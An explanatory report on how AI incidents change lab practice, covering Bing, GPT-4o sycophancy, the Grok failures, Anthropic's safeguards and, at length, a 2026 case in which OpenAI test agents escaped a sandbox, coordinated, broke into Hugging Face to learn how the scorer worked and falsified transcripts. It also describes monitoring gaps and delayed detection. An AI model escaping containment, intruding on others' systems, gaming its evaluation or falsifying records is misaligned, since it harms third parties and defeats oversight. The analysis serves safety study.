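# How AI safety incidents change practice at AI labs and the timing of safety advocacy

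## What is an AI safety incident, and how can one change a lab?

An AI safety incident is an event in which an AI system, or a company's handling of one, causes harm or leads to action that nobody authorised. After such events, the companies that build the most capable AI models have stopped training runs, tightened their computer security and, in some cases, promised to let outsiders examine their work more closely. An incident need not lead to any such change. The reasons some do are especially important to campaigners for AI safety, who have long disagreed over whether to wait for an incident or press their case before one.

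Incidents are influential in this field partly because other evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) found that systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are remains limited for most risks. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who can act early and risk making useless rules, or wait and risk serious harm. A single incident can change minds in a week, but it is poor evidence of how often such incidents occur.

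### Labs, agents and safeguards

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta, that trains the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The term is narrower than "AI developer", which Bengio and colleagues use for any organisation that designs, builds or adapts an AI model or system.

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) adds that people intervene relatively little while it works. This matters for safety because an agent may already have acted on a bad answer, whereas a chatbot's bad answer usually has no effect until a person acts on it.

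Agents also act during training, before any customer can use them. In a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. If the tasks involve running code, labs use a sandbox, a test environment that keeps the model away from outside systems, for instance by limiting its internet access. A sandbox failure can harm people who have never used the lab's products.

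A safety framework is a lab's published rules, usually in if-then form, for which safeguards it needs at each level of model capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a threshold for "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. When OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its unreleased model Astra might have reached that level, it extended stricter monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

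A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given activity is acceptably safe. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that work on safety cases for AI alignment has borrowed the name and the basic idea but rarely treats the safety case as a tool for managing hazards throughout a system's life. This matters for incidents because if a safety case assumes that a sandbox will hold and the sandbox fails, someone has to re-examine the case.

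### Incidents, near-misses, hazards and warning shots

The most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, start from the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of at least one of these kinds:

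- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda count near-misses as hazards because they could have caused harm but did not. The OECD kept both definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), which sets out what an incident report should contain.

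A case in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) illustrates the difference between an incident, a near-miss and a hazard. In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a Baltimore-area high school flagged a student's bag of chips as a firearm, and armed police handcuffed the student. Nobody was injured, but this was an incident because the student temporarily lost his liberty. If a staff member had looked at the image and called off the police, the same error would have been a near-miss. The detector's tendency to mistake snack packaging for guns was a hazard from the day the school switched it on. Near-misses are worth distinguishing from hazards because an investigator can work with a near-miss's date, its log and the people who were on shift, while a hazard may be only a standing weakness that nobody has noticed.

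Some definitions of an incident differ from the OECD's. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use and found that the AI Incident Database, a public repository, includes "near harm", while the EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, includes one kind of event even if no harm results, in which a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring. The deception must materially raise catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer must report it within 15 days. Under a definition that requires actual harm, the same event might never be reported to a regulator.

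If an AI agent enters another company's systems and breaks nothing, the event fits the OECD definition only if the intrusion itself counts as harm to property or a breach of protected rights. Anthropic nevertheless counted such intrusions by its own models as incidents in 2026, and the broader definition, which covers harm *or* unauthorised action, is more useful for studying labs. Such cases also don't fit the older division between safety and security work. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) explains that safety work protects outsiders from the AI system, whereas security work protects the system from malicious outsiders, and that security reports assume an attacker and a victim. When a lab's own agent is the intruder, the lab is both the operator of the system and the source of the attack.

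A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Whether an incident counts as one therefore depends as much on how people interpret it as on the damage it does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recounts that an international scientific panel concluded that stopping this attack gave no assurance that humans could control more capable systems. The panel saw the attack as a warning shot, but someone who blamed a badly configured test would call it only an incident.

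### Five steps from an event to a lasting change

For an event to have a lasting effect on a lab, someone has to detect it, someone with authority has to hear about it, people have to interpret it correctly, and the lab has to change a practice and keep the change. These steps don't always happen in this order (a careful lab may halt a run first and work out what happened later), but a failure at any step can stop the process.

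Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. They add that mature high-risk industries look for near-misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Some incidents come to light only when someone reviews old records. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public drug spending gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI found this on 11 August, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. *Who Can Say No?* reports that after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised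 access to the systems of real organisations.

An alert is of little use until it reaches a person who can stop the activity. Under the rules that OpenAI described in August, alerts about likely violations of a critical security boundary go to the safety, security and research teams. These teams must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, Help Net Security reported. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its network restrictions and reached an outside service. The monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a human reviewer began work three minutes later, but the run continued for roughly two and a half hours, according to Mediafax. OpenAI later revised its procedures for intervening.

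People can misinterpret an incident even when they have the logs. OpenAI found that it had misread some earlier alerts. An agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, so OpenAI concluded that its attempt to reach outside its environment had failed, when requests had in fact got out. It is easy to make this mistake of treating a harmless outcome as proof that the barrier held. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview by the Institute for Security and Technology about its report on loss of control over AI, describes a broader version. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who co-wrote the report, says that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in released products as "glitches". Her team proposes five severity levels, so that policymakers can judge when to step in without settling each technical dispute. The third and fourth levels differ in whether people can still reverse the situation.

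Even a lab that interprets an event correctly may not change its practice, because change takes money and time. OpenAI's stricter monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covered, and the new security standards caused significant costs and delays to research, Help Net Security reported. Deadlines, competition and the need for revenue draw time and staff away from safety work, and this production pressure discourages such spending. A lab may also change too little, by closing the route an agent took but leaving similar routes open.

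A pause is weak evidence of lasting change because it is meant to be temporary. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that OpenAI's pause in September was its second in three months. The first round of repairs may not have been enough, or the company may have kept its new willingness to stop, and both may well be true. Standing arrangements are better evidence. In a publication of 18 November, OpenAI said that it now monitors its models across most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). That was four months after the July attack, so the response had outlasted the news coverage, but it was too early to tell whether the monitoring would continue through a year without incidents.

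### Four tests for crediting a change to an incident

Labs change their practices constantly, for commercial, legal and technical reasons. A claim that an incident caused a particular change is stronger the more of these conditions it meets:

1. The change came after the incident.
2. The lab gave the incident as its reason.
3. The lab had not already planned the change.
4. Labs without such an incident did not make the same change.

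Timing is the easiest evidence to check and the weakest, because several causes can arrive together. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on models intended for release. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connected the pause with the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox. But the pause also followed preliminary evidence that Astra might cross the Critical threshold, and Help Net Security gave both as background. Timing can't show whether OpenAI paused because of Astra alone, because of the escape alone, or only because the two came within weeks of each other.

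A lab's stated reason for a change is helpful evidence, but the lab chooses which reasons to give. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quoted a passage from OpenAI's August announcement that gave a general reason: the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. According to EconoTimes, the company's November account tied the stronger safeguards much more closely to the July attack. Either emphasis can benefit a company, because citing an incident makes it look responsive, while citing growing capability draws attention away from an embarrassment and towards the strength of its models.

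Checking for earlier plans helps avoid crediting an incident with work that was already under way. On 28 May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety practices align with Californian and European legal requirements. If it had come out in August, many observers would have taken it for a response to the attack. But outsiders rarely see a lab's internal plans, so the lack of a published plan is weak evidence that none existed. An incident may also speed up a change the lab already meant to make, in which case only the timing should be credited to the incident.

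Comparison with other labs looks the most scientific of the four, but an incident at one lab can also change the labs it is compared with. Anthropic searched its transcripts after a disclosure by OpenAI, when it knew of no incident of its own. Because both labs tightened up, a simple comparison would suggest that the July attack made no difference, when in fact it changed both. The search also showed that Anthropic had already had incidents it hadn't found, so it was never an incident-free lab to compare against. There are also few frontier labs, and they differ in many ways besides whether they recently had an incident.

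Meeting all four conditions is strong evidence, but not proof, that an incident caused a change. If only the comparison fails, the next step is to find out why the other labs changed too. If they cite the same event, it influenced more labs than it first seemed.

### What lab leaders, safety staff and advocates want

Lab leaders decide whether to stop a run, and stopping one delays their work. After an incident, they generally want a narrow, fixable explanation so that work can resume and customers and regulators stay calm. They may also want their competitors to slow down, because a lab that slows down alone falls behind. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the whole industry must slow its improvement of frontier capabilities. He also committed his own company to permanent, employee-level access for outside evaluators, according to *Who Can Say No?*.

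Safety staff work inside the labs on testing, monitoring and alignment. An incident can win them budget and authority that arguments alone did not, and Heath reported that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August. Most of all, they need to keep that authority after the urgency has passed. An incident can also disrupt their work, since their experiments run on the same computers. OpenAI left many workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and had to put safety and alignment work first.

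Outside advocates, who include campaign groups, independent researchers and former employees, have no control over training runs. They want facts they can use in public and rules that bind every lab, including labs that have had no incident. They therefore care a lot about the disclosure lag, the time between an incident and its disclosure to those affected or to the public. In the Australian case, OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 30 days after finding the intrusion and 84 days after it happened. Some advocates see incidents as focusing events, sudden harms that can open a short policy window for new rules. Others think waiting for one is reckless, because the first incident large enough to persuade everyone may also be too large to recover from.

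## What did earlier incidents change at AI labs?

Most of the incidents that became public between 2023 and early 2026 were failures of products already in wide use, so the labs had to fix them in public. They usually stopped the visible problem within days but less often changed how they decide what to release. Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether those changes lasted.

### Bing's chat limits

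In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, using a model from OpenAI. In long conversations the chatbot went off topic or gave rude answers, and users posted the results online. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published a two-hour exchange in which it declared its love for him. On 17 February, ten days after unveiling the chatbot, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to TechHQ's *Microsoft limiting Bing AI chatbot sessions to five queries*.

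Microsoft limited the length of Bing chats because, according to its notice to users, *The new Bing & Edge*, very long sessions can confuse the underlying model. Most people found their answer within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the limit caused little disruption. Microsoft could also impose it without retraining the model.

Microsoft began to relax its limits on Bing chats almost at once. Within about a week it had raised the caps to six turns per session and 60 per day and said it meant to bring back longer chats, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. The daily cap reached 100 on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). By 25 March the caps were 20 and 200, four times what they had been 36 days earlier,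 according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). Microsoft never presented the original caps as permanent, so raising them wasn't necessarily backsliding. But the higher caps don't show whether the model had become steadier in long conversations or Microsoft had become more tolerant of occasional bad ones.

### The breach that OpenAI kept private

Also in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government. This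 account comes from *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star and based on two anonymous sources. The public learned of the breach from that report, about 15 months after staff did.

The breach prompted an argument inside OpenAI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked there on preventing harm from future AI, sent the board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it.

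The breach is hard to link to any particular change. By July 2024 OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency. The committee came after the breach, but OpenAI described it as a way to handle the risks of future technology, and its head of security said the company had been investing in security since years before ChatGPT. OpenAI may well have tightened its defences in 2023 without saying so. Fortune (2024) covered the breach alongside a flaw in an OpenAI desktop app, which the company had already patched by encrypting users' stored conversations. That flaw had an obvious repair that outsiders could check, whereas no single patch would have resolved Aschenbrenner's complaint, which was about whether the whole company could withstand a foreign intelligence service.

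### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI was far more open about an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

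The fault arose in training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates the model's answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and the relative weight of these signals shapes the model's behaviour. This update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

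Of the five steps from an event to a lasting change, detection was the first to fail, before launch. Results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test questions, and in the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. A flattering chatbot can do harm without a malicious user, but the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users.

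OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before release, and some of these testers said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

The testers' doubts reached people with the authority to stop the launch, so the second step worked. Those people gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' unease and launched the update, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The decision was understandable, because the testers had no measurements to support their doubts and users in the A/B test clearly liked the update. But users' approval was poor evidence about the fault the testers had half noticed, because a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in a test of whether they are pleased.

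OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's flattery clearly contradicted the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should act. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he said were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and suggested that the earlier wording could have caused the flattery. But a difference between the prompts is weak evidence for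 that, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt as an emergency fix.

On 2 May, a week after the rollout, OpenAI announced changes to its launch review:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the launch process.
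- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an "alpha" phase.
- OpenAI would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

The software developer Willison (2025) had found the company's first statement thin, but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* he compared this one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

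OpenAI said it made these changes because of the incident, and they addressed the decision to launch as well as the faulty model. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the incident, which led OpenAI to use existing research in its launch process sooner.

At least part of the change lasted. The system card for GPT-5, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, included results for sycophancy. The promise to hold back a launch because of testers' doubts alone is much harder to check, because a lab doesn't have to announce a launch it called off.

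### Lawsuits and parental controls

OpenAI also admitted in the post-mortem that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. The company said this use would become a larger part of its safety work. The most visible result for families came only after a lawsuit.

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had died that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the chatbot had validated his suicidal thoughts. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, similar to what Microsoft had found with Bing. OpenAI announced parental controls on 2 September and released them on 29 September, 34 days after the suit. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours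 when ChatGPT was unavailable, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

OpenAI said in its announcement that this work was already under way, so the suit may have influenced the timing more than the idea. An earlier warning had come in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a smaller chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

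The parental controls stayed in place after the first wave of coverage, and in January 2026 OpenAI began to add software that estimates whether a user is under 18. Age estimates matter because parental controls help only if a family sets them up, and the parents of a teenager who hides heavy chatbot use may never think to link the accounts.

### Four failures of Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users on Musk's social network, X. It failed conspicuously four times in eleven months, and each time xAI or X announced a fix.

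The first failure was a small one in February 2025, when users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, Fortune (2025) reported. xAI removed it after people pointed it out. Babuschkin blamed the employee, who he said had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", but his explanation also meant that one person could change a public chatbot's instructions unchecked.

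Three months later, in the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about white South Africans. xAI restored the old prompt and on 16 May blamed an unauthorised modification, as The Decoder reported. This time it also promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI already had a review process, and whoever made the edit had got round it.

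The new procedures did not prevent the third failure. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI added a public instruction over the 4 July weekend for Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. xAI instead said that a code update on the night of 7 July had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot's replies, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

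On either explanation, the May procedures addressed the wrong problem. Prompt review guards against employees acting without permission, but it doesn't protect against changes the company wants to make, and it may miss old instructions that return through another part of the code.

xAI's publication of its prompts also had gaps. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed for the July failure did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested that it publish each new prompt automatically. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) recorded in November that xAI still regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their frontier systems. The institute, a nonprofit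 that campaigns on AI risk, attributed xAI's openness to the February and May incidents. Anthropic had published the prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, so a lab could adopt the practice without such an incident.

In the fourth failure, around the end of 2025, people used Grok to undress images of real women and, in some cases, children. This failure did not involve employees changing prompts. The research group AI Forensics studied images from 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be 18 or younger. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's online safety law, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and demanded an answer by 9 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports these figures and dates. Ofcom then opened a formal investigation,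 which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) dates to 12 January.

On 14 January X said that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images, but only in countries where they are illegal, DW reported. The fix seems to have been incomplete at first. Taylor Wessing cited reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear the next morning, and that the changes did not cover every version of Grok on X.

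Ofcom welcomed the restrictions but kept its investigation open, according to Reuters' *UK presses on with Grok deepfake probe despite Musk’s climbdown* (2026). Ofcom was still issuing updates on the case nine months later, including *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

Even after the repairs, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on 37 indicators, lowered xAI's overall grade from a D to an F in July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that xAI also dropped from fourth place to seventh. The index is too broad to isolate the effect of the Grok incidents, but xAI's F for current harms makes it hard to argue that the company had learned from four public failures how to prevent another.

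### Stricter safeguards without an incident

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard than it had applied to any earlier model. No incident prompted this. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, requires stricter safeguards if a model reaches a set capability threshold, or if the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below it. The main concern was help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 required ASL-3, but its testing had not ruled this out, so it applied the standard as a precaution.

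OpenAI also had unclear evidence before it released its GPT-4o update a month earlier. A few testers had doubts, but OpenAI had no rule requiring it to give them weight, so it went ahead. Anthropic had a written rule to treat uncertainty as a reason for more protection. The stakes were different, and Anthropic did not delay its model indefinitely or abandon it. The safeguards allowed Anthropic to release Opus 4 under its own policy, so the change also served a commercial purpose.

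Anthropic also had more time than a lab in the middle of a scandal. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but began to put the standard in place because it expected later models to come closer to the threshold, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). This let it build and test measures that take more than a few days to develop. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen what goes into and comes out of the model, block a narrow range of dangerous weapons information. More than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access, protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, this gives security staff more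 time to catch a theft.

The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, and Anthropic reserved the right to loosen the protections if it later found that Opus 4 did not need them. Labs that write their own safety policies can also change them, and Anthropic changed the policy behind these protections within a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and is organised around a safety roadmap and risk reports, with notes on the safety levels in an appendix. The new policy does not mean that Anthropic removed the safeguards it had already built.

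### Misuse by outsiders

In mid-September 2025, four months after adopting its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' systems. The ASL-3 classifiers did not cover this kind of misuse, because Anthropic had designed them only for CBRN weapons. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the work.

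Over ten days, Anthropic banned the attackers' accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then expanded its misuse detection and improved its classifiers for detecting cyberattacks. It also began to prototype systems for spotting autonomous attacks early, and incorporated what it had learned into its policies on cyber harm. Anthropic disclosed the attacks publicly on 13 November, about two months after detecting them.

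Anthropic did not withdraw Claude Code. It argued that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it useful to defenders, and its investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. That argument may be right, but it also lets a company keep selling the product. A lab that finds a hostile outsider misusing its model can ban the outsider and improve its monitoring without reconsidering its decision to release the model.

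The monitoring work began before the espionage campaign. Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report covered an earlier, less automated series of attacks, and the company was still publishing misuse reports in September 2026. The campaign therefore wasn't the reason Anthropic started reporting misuse. Anthropic did name it as the reason for improving its cyber classifiers, but only Anthropic can see how well those work.

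### When labs patched and when they changed procedures

Labs made narrow patches when one quick action could end the visible harm. Microsoft shortened conversations, xAI deleted a line from a prompt and X blocked a type of image. A quick patch is a sensible first response, since the harm would continue while the lab worked on a more thorough repair. But once the visible harm stops, the lab has much less reason to investigate why its checks let the product through.

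Labs changed their procedures when they could not easily avoid explaining why an existing safeguard had failed. OpenAI had to explain why it had launched the GPT-4o update after its own testers raised doubts. In May 2025, xAI had to explain how somebody had got past its review, after giving a very similar explanation in February. In both cases, fixing only the product would have left an obvious gap. Repetition probably also mattered for xAI, because after the February failure it had only deleted a line and criticized an employee.

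Lawsuits and regulators mostly produced changes to products. The Raine suit hastened parental controls, and X restricted Grok's images two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Both measures changed what users can do without requiring the company to decide differently about its next launch. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that courts and regulators can easily see whether a feature exists, while outsiders have little evidence of whether a company's launch meetings have improved.

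The OpenAI forum breach led to no public patch or change of procedure. This may be partly because the breach was not public for more than a year, so no customer, journalist or legislator could ask what the company had done about it. The pressure came from one employee's memo, which the board could answer in private.

Even when labs changed their procedures, the changes targeted the most recent failure. xAI's review covered prompt edits, but its next problems came soon after from a code update and an image tool. OpenAI's new tests would catch another sycophantic model, but only its broader promise to listen to uneasy testers would help with a kind of fault that nobody has identified yet.

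## Which incidents of 2026 mattered most, and what warning signs were missed?

The July attack on Hugging Face mattered more than any other AI safety incident of 2026 because of its scale and what it revealed. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together for days to break into the company without OpenAI knowing. After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic went through its old test records and found intrusions going back to April. OpenAI's own investigation showed that its staff had seen agents misbehaving similarly weeks earlier and had let the tests continue.

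### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the filters that stop its public products from helping with cyberattacks and relied on a sandbox to contain the agents.

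The attack involved two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers, with more safeguards. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

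OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. On 8 July some of them got past both restrictions. That evening, one agent started what became the main message board, on a shared internal service. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. They divided up the work, recruited one another for experiments and agreed on signals for "stop" and "hold" to avoid disrupting each other's work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed parts of the work on to other agents.

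The agents turned to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host material related to their tests. They broke into its production systems on 11 July, and by that afternoon about 700 agents, most of those then using the board, had joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also copied four private code repositories. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the attackers spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, and the company recovered about 17,600 of their actions from between 9 and 13 July.

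The attack did little damage to customers because the agents had a narrow goal. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to cybersecurity tests, according to a statement in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Agents with the same access but a different goal could have done far more harm, so the attack was also a near miss.

### Who noticed the attack

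Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its system for sorting security alerts, which uses a language model, linked several signals and flagged the attack. On 16 July, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

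Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI help to read the attack logs, but the first commercial models they tried refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. OpenAI had lifted such restrictions for the agents that carried out the attack. The investigators switched to an openly available model that they ran on their own computers.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests. Two days later a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and staff began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials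 because of the break-in. OpenAI told the public the next day.

OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were involved until nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, and it was lucky to find out even then. It found out only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. That separate attack triggered the alert on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report lists no alert from the days when its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face might well have traced the attack anyway, because it had found the address of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

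### What the agents were after

In much of the early coverage, journalists assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions and calls it reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

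Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Each task asked the agent to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it had broken into a target program. Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. However, their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts, the step-by-step records of their work, and fail them if they had obtained the flag improperly.

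The scorer made no such check. Hundreds of the agents broke into a company to get around it, when they could probably have passed by handing in their flags.

The motive matters because the two explanations call for different fixes. Hiding the answers better, a fix for agents that are looking for them, would have done little here, because the agents already had the flags and were trying to make cheating look like honest work. Stricter scoring might not have helped either, since the agents went to Hugging Face because they expected a strict scorer.

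Many agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found clear interest in doing so among at least 20% of the agents they studied. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, all of them small tests as far as the investigators could tell. When the agents reasoned about falsification, they always had the automated scorer in mind, never a human reader, and OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is only partly reassuring, because people can't read the transcripts of tens of thousands of agents and a lab has to leave most of the checking to software.

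Impossible tasks made all of this more likely. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task had less reason to look for another way to pass. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had longer to work on a task.

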